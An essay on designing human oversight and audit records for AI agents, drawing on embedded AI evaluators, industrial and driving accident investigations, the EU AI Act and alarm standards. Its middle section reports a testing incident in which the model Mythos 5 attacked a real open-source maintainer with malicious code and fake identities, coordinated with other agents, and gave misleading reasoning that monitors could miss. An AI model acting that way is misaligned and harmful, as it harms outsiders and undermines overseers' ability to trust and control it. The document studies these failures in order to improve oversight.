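*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the information auditors might need into four kinds. Structural information includes safety policies and organisation charts, and procedural information includes internal reports and the design of safeguards. Operational information comes from staff interviews and incident records. Technical information includes logs, code and monitoring systems. Auditors with technical information can reach better-founded conclusions, but each person who has it adds to the risk of a leak.

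AI companies have recently started giving outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions.

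METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report shows why access matters. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate of just below two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

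The public statement was not false, but only someone with the private report could tell how close the estimate was. Brinsa also complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence, so readers still have to trust METR.

OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers), and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). They work on site in a secure environment, under rules about conflicts of interest and when they may publish.

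Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a four-month project in which six people will examine whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls during training, testing and use inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which staff will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviours such as deception. Like Mohl and colleagues, Transluce's staff are auditing the tests as well as the models.

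In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot falls short of the promise.

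Before the pilot began, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's. Outside assessors used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before its release. But a model can do serious harm inside the company long before that. The risk also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model, which assessors can't check by questioning the finished model.

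Under the pilot, Apollo Research has access only within an agreed scope, so it could miss problems outside that scope. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Such an explanation lets readers tell whether the assessors looked for a problem and found none or were unable to look, although it doesn't expand the assessors' access.

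## Accident and incident reports

Outside assessors at AI companies can examine only what their agreements allow. Accident investigators usually have more access. They can collect the equipment's records and question nearly everyone involved, sometimes for months. They count as auditors because they work after the event. Their best reports also describe what the person on duty could see, so readers can compare what the display showed with what the equipment recorded.

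### Three Mile Island's alarm printer

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

The operators had plenty of information, but much of it was unhelpful. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the President's Commission found that the control room had no way of suppressing the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Several instruments went off their scales because they were not designed to follow an accident. The stuck valve had a light, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The reviewer who trusted the agent's list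 of items in the shopping cart made the same kind of mistake.

Alarms were a poor signal even on ordinary days. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. With that many lit, an operator has to remember which ones are normal to tell whether a new one matters. Operators also testified that a maintenance tag on the panel had hidden an indicator light for one of the emergency feedwater valves.

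A computer also printed the alarms on paper. In principle, the printout could have shown operators the order in which the alarms came in, which is hard to work out from a wall of lights. But the printer fell far behind events, and at one point it jammed and lost information.

The printout served as both an operator display and a log, and it worked much worse as a display than as a log. An operator can do very little with a line that arrives long after the alarm, but an investigator can read it weeks later and lose nothing, provided that it gives the time of the alarm itself. The jam harmed both operators and investigators, because the information that operators didn't get was also missing from the record.

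A faster printer would have helped only partly, because the operators would still have had over 100 alarms to read. They needed a way to tell which few alarms mattered, a problem that later alarm standards address. The investigators could sort the alarms by importance afterwards, when they knew what had happened to the reactor.

Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the control room, recognised the danger of too many alarms at the design stage but never resolved it. An operator complained about the problem after an incident in April 1978, almost a year before the accident. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, he had enough knowledge but no causal power.

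### The safety driver in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had modified into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the automated system failed.

According to the preliminary report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, she also had to monitor diagnostic messages on a screen in the dashboard and tag events for later review. She was both overseeing the car at run time and preparing material for auditors, and she could not look at the road and the screen at once. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. The second person had done much of the record-keeping.

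The car gave its driver almost no warning. Smart Cities Dive reported that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and so failed to predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled the automated emergency braking because it behaved erratically. The article *Blind Spot* reports that the driver got an alert one second after the software recognised the emergency. By then the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

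NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber designed its software to delay planned braking for one second after detecting a hazard, so that false alarms would not make the car brake or swerve unnecessarily. The driver could have used that second to take over, but she received no alert when it began.

If the car had alerted its driver when it first detected Herzberg, and the driver had taken over in three seconds, close to the average in driving experiments, she would have had about 150 feet left to stop. A car braking hard from 40 miles an hour needs about 80 feet. But the software had not yet identified a pedestrian, so an alert that early would also have sounded for many harmless objects, and the driver might soon have learned to ignore it.

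A better alert might not have been enough, because the driver was looking away from the road. The camera inside the car showed her glancing down several times before the crash. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's interface and that neither of her phones was in use until she called for help. Fortune reported that, by the end of the investigation, the official account was that she had been watching a video on a mobile device. Investigators needed evidence beyond the camera footage to establish what she was looking at. Similarly, a log of an overseer's clicks doesn't by itself establish what the overseer was paying attention to.

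NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that Uber could check its operators' behavior after the fact but rarely did. If operators were often glancing down, a reviewer who watched an hour or two of cabin footage a week would probably have noticed before the fatal collision.

The car's records let investigators follow the software's changing classifications to within a tenth of a second, but the driver had seen none of those classifications.

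### Forty-five seconds of Cruise video

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her 20 feet, according to Fortune (2024).

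No remote worker could have stopped the Cruise car in time to prevent the dragging. Even at walking pace, a car covers 20 feet in under five seconds, and the worker would first have had to understand that there was a person underneath. Because the car had no driver aboard, Cruise's staff dealt with the dragging as auditors, whose job was to find out what the car had done and tell the authorities.

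Cruise employees had a short clip of the collision within minutes, but it ended before the car pulled over. By the next morning they had the full 45-second video, which had nine panes and showed the car dragging the pedestrian. Ziniti (2024), in *Cruise's Handling of the October Incident*, notes that none of the 75 employees in the company's crisis channel watched the full video for hours after it became available.

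Some employees knew about the dragging but had not told the colleagues who had to brief regulators the next day. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that those colleagues found out "on the fly", while watching the video with the regulators.

Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) reports that two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to miss. The video had nine panes, and someone following one can easily overlook the other eight. A graph of the car's speed would have been much harder to misread, because the line would have dropped to zero, risen and dropped again. Searching by the car's own label would not have helped, because the car had labelled the event a side impact.

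The same problem then recurred in the briefings, with a new audience. Cruise's staff tried to play the full video, but connection problems interrupted it in several meetings. Even when it played to the end, nobody pointed out that the car had dragged the woman. Staff preferred to let the "video speak for itself". The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October and accused it of failing to disclose what the car had done.

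Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. In a summary that Cruise published, the firm concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators in these briefings. If that is right, a company can have a complete recording of an accident, show it to its regulator in good faith, and still leave the regulator uninformed. The officials needed one sentence stating that the car had moved 20 feet with a woman underneath it, with a link to the pane and second of the recording that showed this.

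### Three days before an alert

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in July 2026 while testing how well AI agents can hack. It had set the agents a challenge on a simulated network, given them internet access, and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse, which was common practice in such tests.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to its model Mythos 5. In the worst of these, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

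Nobody was watching the runs live. The unsanctioned activity started on 25 July, and AISI learned of it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious submission. They had stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI therefore took up to three days to notice the behaviour, but an hour to understand it and act. OpenAI had the opposite problem in September, when its software detected the incident quickly but staff took hours to stop the job. A faster stop button would barely have helped AISI. AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now building such monitoring.

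The malicious code failed because an outside maintainer rejected it. A change to an open-source project has no effect until a maintainer accepts it, so the submission worked like an approval prompt, and the maintainer was the only person whose approval it needed. The maintainer could read the whole submission and had no stake in whether the agent finished its task, while the employee in the invoice office has neither advantage. AISI adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

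AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scanning and expert reading, and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions. Some could be understood only by comparing runs. One agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A person watching a single run would have seen an agent leave the messages or use them, but not both.

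The review also found that in a number of runs, a mistake in the task prompt had made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake may have made the agent more likely to break them, but it can't be the full explanation, because the agent sometimes broke them even when the prompt was correct.

### Replaying the run

AISI could also rerun the event with one thing changed, which accident investigators can rarely do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), another AI system simulated realistic responses to the agent's actions, based on the original records, so the investigators did not have to restore the original environment. The replays had no contact with the internet.

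In long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier part of an agent's history with a summary. The researchers replayed the task from the summary made just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. In some replays they let the model carry on with its task, and in others they asked it about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

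After about four such edits, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. An explicit "DO NOT ATTACK" section had far more effect, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Anthropic's replays gave similar results. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy* (2026), the model stopped unprompted in 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5% of replays with added evidence that the developers were real.

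Asking the agent in an approval prompt whether its next action could hurt anyone may therefore not be enough to prevent harm. Mythos 5 might well have answered correctly and then taken the action anyway. Software could still use the answer to hold any action that the agent describes as harmful, but the replays did not test this.

The agent's unprompted reasoning would have been even less useful. Mythos 5 often stated that its targets were part of the simulation, and often on poor grounds. It once treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. An overseer with fourteen seconds might find this persuasive. Software might too. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour in a separate incident, because the reasoning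 made it look acceptable. It therefore seems sensible to hide an agent's explanations from whoever or whatever approves its actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does with its classifier.

Replays can't establish whether the poor reasoning caused the attack or only justified what the model was already doing. Models may also notice that the setting is artificial. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement is real.

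### Looking for earlier cases

An organisation that discovers one incident by luck has to check whether it has missed others. AISI went back through about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

After scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. A fourth incident, from January 2026, was in that set, so reading the 141,000 more carefully would not have found it.

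The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looking for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At five minutes a transcript, one person would need more than 400 working years to read the flagged ones, so using a model was the only practical option. The reassuring result therefore depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of Claude, even when their reasoning makes it look acceptable.

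### What accident reports leave out

Investigators wrote about these events because something went wrong. The 52 alarms lit at Three Mile Island were also lit on ordinary days, and the operators must have noticed and fixed many faults using the same panel. The President's Commission had good reason to criticise the alarms, but we cannot learn from its report how often operators succeeded despite them.

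Suppose a company uses one display on 90% of its shifts and another on the remaining 10%, and nine of its ten accidents happen with the first display. The accident reports alone will make that display look much worse, although both have the same accident rate per shift. To compare the two, the company also has to count the shifts without accidents.

AISI's report is a partial exception, because staff reviewed every run of the test, including those in which nothing went wrong. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs (8%). But these agents had open internet access, disabled safeguards and a sometimes faulty prompt, and AISI warns that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The report contains even less evidence about how often overseers succeed. One maintainer refused a malicious submission, but it is not known how many others would have accepted it.

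Investigators also know the outcome, which can bias their conclusions. The President's Commission blamed the operators' actions for turning an incident into a serious accident, but it also listed failings in their training, their procedures and the control room, and was "convinced that an accident like Three Mile Island was eventually inevitable". That conclusion sounds like hindsight bias, but the best evidence for it dates from before the accident, when nobody could have adjusted it to fit the outcome. This evidence includes the designers' unresolved worry about alarms and the operator's complaint.

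The cabin video from Tempe is hard to judge fairly because anyone who watches it knows that the car is about to kill a woman, so every glance down looks reckless. Footage from the driver's uneventful trips would show whether she was behaving unusually that night. If she wasn't, the job was probably as much to blame as she was.

Who writes the report also matters. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length while leaving out GM's. AISI investigated its own test and Anthropic investigated its own model, although METR is due to review the AISI incident independently. Even the NTSB relied on Uber for some claims, such as the company's statement that its updated software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact.

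Finally, reports tend to emphasise causes that leave records. A camera filmed the Tempe driver's every glance, but no instrument measured the effect of Uber's decision to remove the second person from the car. The NTSB criticised that decision, but an auditor with only the car's data and the cabin video could not have found it and would probably have blamed the driver alone.

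## Standards and law on operator displays and audit records

Investigators of the Tempe crash could follow the software's changing classifications only because the car had recorded them. Companies mostly decide what to record and what to show the person on duty. The European Union's AI Act will restrict these choices for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people's credit.

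### Four articles of the AI Act

The Act gives most duties to the provider, the company that develops a system, and some to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The opening paragraphs of Article 14, on human oversight, require providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with suitable interface tools (reprinted in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*).

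VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary by a German engineering association, lists what the interface must let overseers do: understand the system's limits, monitor and stop the system, interpret its outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak safeguard, since experiments have found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias.

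Three other articles deal wholly or partly with records:

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement | Role it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | An interface and controls for effective oversight | Mostly the run-time overseer |
| 12 | Provider | A system that records events automatically | Both |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs it controls for at least six months | Mostly the auditor |
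| 26 | Deployer | Competent overseers with authority, monitoring of use, and keeping the logs it controls for at least six months | Both |

According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the logs must help people detect risks, help providers follow their systems after sale, and help deployers monitor operation. The same log must therefore be useful both during operation and long afterwards.

The EU AI Act sets stricter requirements for the overseer's interface than for the auditor's. Article 13 comes closest to requiring an audit tool. It says the instructions must describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. A provider could probably meet this requirement with a large log file and a page explaining its columns.

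The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must identify the people who verified each match.

Six months is also a short time for studying rare behaviour. The invoice office would have 12,000 runs in its log after six months. If the agent did something harmful once in 5,000 runs, the log would contain two or three examples on average, with a 9% chance of containing none. Six months is only a minimum, but invoices and emails contain personal data, so keeping everything for years carries legal risks.

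None of these duties has begun. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

### Draft standards for oversight and logging

A company that follows one of the Act's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that the standard covers. By October 2026, only the quality management standard had come out. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published practical advice on human oversight for companies to use in the meantime.

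The standards committee first planned one document on logging, transparency and human oversight, but has since split it. The draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. According to DIN, the German standards body, the draft on human oversight followed in August, with comments open until 7 October.

DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), its edition of the oversight draft, has separate clauses for retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It distinguishes the work of overseers from that of auditors more clearly than any of the other official texts, although separate clauses do not necessarily require separate screens. The draft also covers reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, which brings it much closer to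 the human-factors evidence than Article 14.

Mistakes in the first edition may take a while to fix. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut for late AI standards. If the response to a draft is positive, members skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with comments in the next version. A flaw in the oversight draft might therefore be published even if a psychologist pointed it out in September.

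ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft by June 2026, as Adam Leon Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture*. The European logging draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), draft guidance on human oversight, was open for comment until February 2026.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) contains an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Under the draft, logging functions shall enable the recording of events that bear on identified risks, and timestamps shall give the time of the event itself. At Three Mile Island, timestamps of this kind made a late printout useful to investigators. The technical documentation shall, where applicable, specify what happens when the log runs out of memory. The draft's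 general list of what logs "can" hold includes human decisions and explanatory notes, but it does not require anyone to record them.

According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what to log until a system is running. The European draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. Auditors are well placed to do this because they are usually the ones who discover that something is missing from the log.

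### Showing that oversight works

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, published *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper on why human oversight often fails. It concentrates on real-time oversight because a person can still prevent harm at that stage. Its examples show how a control can exist but be of little use, though the paper does not interpret the law.

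From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but they had too much work and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. An inspector who checked only for an override function would have missed these obstacles.

The EDPS also recommends that systems show how confident they are and give a clear rationale for each decision. But in an experiment with 220 clinicians that the EDPS describes, incorrect treatment recommendations did the most damage when they came with limited explanations that were easy to understand. So a display should probably put evidence the overseer can check ahead of a persuasive summary.

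Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to test whether a company complies with Article 14. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that there is a stop button and that overseers have been trained and told about automation bias. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but it gives little evidence of whether the overseers catch anything. A conventional approval prompt has a "deny" button and could pass such a checklist, but people using one in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved more than half of the harmful requests.

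The alternative is to have people oversee the system for a while and count the errors they catch. This test requires people who know how to run experiments, and its results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test after an update or a change of staff.

Sample size is another difficulty. Suppose the invoice office plants 20 harmful requests and the employee stops 16. Her measured hit rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 56% to 94%, so she could be missing anywhere from 6% to 44% of harmful requests. If she stopped 80 of 100, the interval would narrow to 71% to 87%. But the longer test would take five months at one planted request per working day, and by then the company has probably changed the agent.

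Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. That is sensible, but an override button that nobody uses might pass the checklist without raising any doubt. Requiring a small test with planted cases would be better wherever oversight is a main safeguard.

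### Alarm rates in control rooms

Process plants already have numerical limits on alarm rates. The usual cautionary example is the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before it. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of industrial equipment users, rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation as very likely to be acceptable, one every five minutes as manageable, one every two minutes as likely to be over-demanding, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. It rates more than 100 alarms in the ten minutes after a plant upset as definitely excessive.

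The American standard ISA-18.2 has similar targets: about six alarms an hour is acceptable, and about twelve is the maximum manageable. The invoice office can compare its options with these limits, assuming an eight-hour day:

| What reaches the employee | Average interval | EEMUA 191 rating |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt for each of 2,000 actions | 14 seconds | Very likely unacceptable |
| Alerts from a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate | 2.4 minutes | Close to over-demanding |
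| Prompts for the 100 actions that send data outside | 4.8 minutes | About manageable |
| Alerts from a detector that is right 99% of the time | 22 minutes | Very likely acceptable |

The detector in the last row easily passes the rate limit even though 20 of its 22 daily alerts are false. A company should therefore set a target for the share of alerts that are correct as well as for their number.

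Under ISA-18.2, an alarm signals a malfunction or abnormal condition that needs a timely response. Approval prompts also don't quite fit this definition, since 999 of the invoice agent's 1,000 prompts appear when nothing is wrong. Refinery engineers would remove an alarm that went off that often without a problem.

The numbers come mostly from industrial experience, including a 1998 survey for Britain's Health and Safety Executive in which Bransby and Jenkinson visited plants and questioned operators. They don't come from experiments that varied the alarm rate and counted mistakes. ISA-18.2 treats its targets as approximate, because the right number depends on the process, the operator's skill and the display. For AI oversight, exceeding the targets is a useful warning sign, but staying within them doesn't show that a display is safe.

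NUREG-0700, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines for reviewing control-room displays, dates from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. It distinguishes filtering an alarm, which makes it unavailable to the operator, from suppressing it, which keeps it off the main display but lets the operator call it up. Under the guidelines, filtering is suitable only for signals with no operational significance. By that standard, software that blocks an AI agent's action may suppress the notice but should not filter it, so that the overseer can still see what was blocked.

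NUREG-0700 also calls for a visible change in the display when a sensor or instrument fails. Without such a change, the employee couldn't tell whether there were no alerts because nothing had gone wrong or because the monitor that sends them had crashed. The guidelines draw on research, older standards and operating experience, so a feature may be included without experimental evidence to support it.

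### Separate transparency for users and investigators

IEEE 7001, a 2021 engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, rates a system on a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Information counts as transparent only if it is honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form the recipient can understand.

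For users, one step up the scale is being able to ask why the system has just done something, and a higher step is being able to ask what it would do in a given situation. The answers help users decide what to do next. Investigators need a recording that began before the accident, and at higher levels it includes the system's decisions and the reasons for them. An agent that explained each email perfectly and then deleted the explanation could score well for users and badly for investigators.

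A committee wrote the scales without basing them on an experiment on which information helps which people. The scales also suit a robot whose program records the real reason for each decision better than they do a language model. Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating its targets as simulated, so an auditor has to check an agent's recorded reasons against what it did.

### The employee's display

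These texts and experiments are enough to sketch a design for the invoice agent. In the tables below, "text" means that a law, standard or guide requires or recommends the feature for the systems it covers. "Experiment" means that people performed better in a test with the feature, or one close to it. "Judgement" covers everything else, including inferences from accidents. The AI Act would not oblige this office to adopt any of these features, because reconciling suppliers' invoices is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

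The employee now gets prompts only for the 100 or so actions a day that send data outside the company, instead of approving all 2,000. Software screens the rest and holds anything suspicious for her. At the speeds in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 100 prompts with a consequence statement would take her about 55 minutes a day.

| Feature of the operator display | Basis |
|---|---|
| The user's limit, the file's history and the consequence together | Experiment: fewer harmful approvals than with a conventional prompt, but no firm advantage over a full log |
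| File history from the system's own records, not the agent's account | Judgement |
| The agent's explanation hidden until she has made a first decision | Judgement |
| Buttons to refuse the action and stop the agent | Text: Article 14 |
| A button to hold the email and ask the user | Judgement |
| A sound for urgent alerts | Experiment: people detect sounds more reliably |
| Planted test requests, with feedback afterwards | Experiment: people found more targets like the planted ones |
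| No more than about 12 alerts an hour | Text: ISA-18.2 |
| A clear warning when the monitor is not working | Text: NUREG-0700 |
| A link to the full trace | Judgement |

This screen has no "always allow" button. The employee can grant standing permissions on a separate page, where each one has an expiry date. Leaving the button out is also a judgement call, but rules that allow any script show how much people can permit with one click.

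### The auditor's tool

Each month the auditor reads 100 random runs, plus about 30 that he or a scanner picks out, which takes roughly 11 hours. If none of the random runs has a problem, he can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all runs do, provided he would recognise one. The random sample is too small to rule out rare leaks, so he depends on the employee's refusals and the scanner to find them.

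| Feature of the audit tool | Basis |
|---|---|
| The outcome hidden until he has judged the decision | Judgement: experiments establish the bias, but none tested this remedy on agent traces |
| A field for explaining how the run could have ended differently | Experiment: a similar exercise reduced hindsight bias |
| Random and hand-picked runs kept apart | Judgement, following log-analysis practice |
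| Search and scanners that cite the passages they rely on | Judgement |
| Separate marks for what the agent reported and what other records confirm | Judgement |
| Replay with one thing changed | Judgement |
| A page showing what became of each finding | Judgement |

Most of this table is based on judgement. Researchers have tested far more displays for people who approve actions than tools for people who review those actions. In the best test of a review interface, people using the new design caught no more errors than people using the original trace.

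### The shared record

The overseer's and the auditor's screens draw on the same record. It has to be complete enough for the auditor to reconstruct a decision, and fast enough to search that the overseer can see a file's history while an email is on hold.

| What the record captures | Basis |
|---|---|
| Events relevant to risk, with the time they happened | Text: Article 12 and the ISO/IEC logging draft |
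| Human overrides and other interventions | Text: the ISO/IEC draft includes human oversight among its triggers for logging |
| Actions that the employee refused or the software blocked | Judgement |
| The prompt exactly as she saw it, and what she opened before deciding | Judgement |
| Where each file's contents came from | Judgement, although the display's main feature depends on it |
| The model version, instructions and permissions in force | Judgement |
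| Independent evidence, such as the email server's confirmation | Judgement |
| Retention for at least six months | Text: Articles 19 and 26 |

A company is most likely to leave out the copy of the operator's screen, because the log already has the underlying facts. But an auditor can't tell from a timestamped override event whether a warning was visible or the operator had to scroll down to see it.

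Recording what an overseer opens is a form of workplace surveillance. The office should tell her about it and use the records to improve the display, not to rank staff. If the office wants written reasons, it should ask for them after a random sample of both approvals and refusals, so that refusing is no more work than approving.

### Passing a finding from one role to the other

Suppose the employee holds the email with report.csv, and the user confirms that it should not be sent. Her part takes under a minute. The held email then appears in the auditor's queue with its trace, what her screen showed and the user's answer, so nobody has to write him a report.

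He searches the past month for other attachments built from raw invoice rows and finds ten that went out. Before he proposes a rule, the tool runs it over the month's 2,000 traces. If the rule would have held those ten and 30 harmless attachments, the employee would get about two extra alerts a day. One in four would be correct, a far better rate than for most of the alerts in the earlier calculations.

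The proposal goes to the manager responsible for the agent, who must accept or reject it by a set date and give a reason. The tutors in Faas and colleagues' study had no such step, and after three months they were still unsure whether their comments mattered. If the manager accepts, the rule takes effect on the employee's display with a one-line explanation in terms she knows, such as "contains individual invoices", and the office adds similar emails to its planted tests.

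Some findings are too urgent to wait for this. If the auditor discovers that the agent is still sending out invoice rows, he needs to be able to pause it himself and explain afterwards. He is then acting as a run-time overseer and should have the same stop button as the employee.

A month later, he checks how many of the new alerts were correct and whether the employee still opens them. If nearly all were false, he narrows the rule or removes it. Without this review, each leak would add another alert, and within a few years her screen could look like the panel at Three Mile Island, which had 52 alarms lit on an ordinary day.
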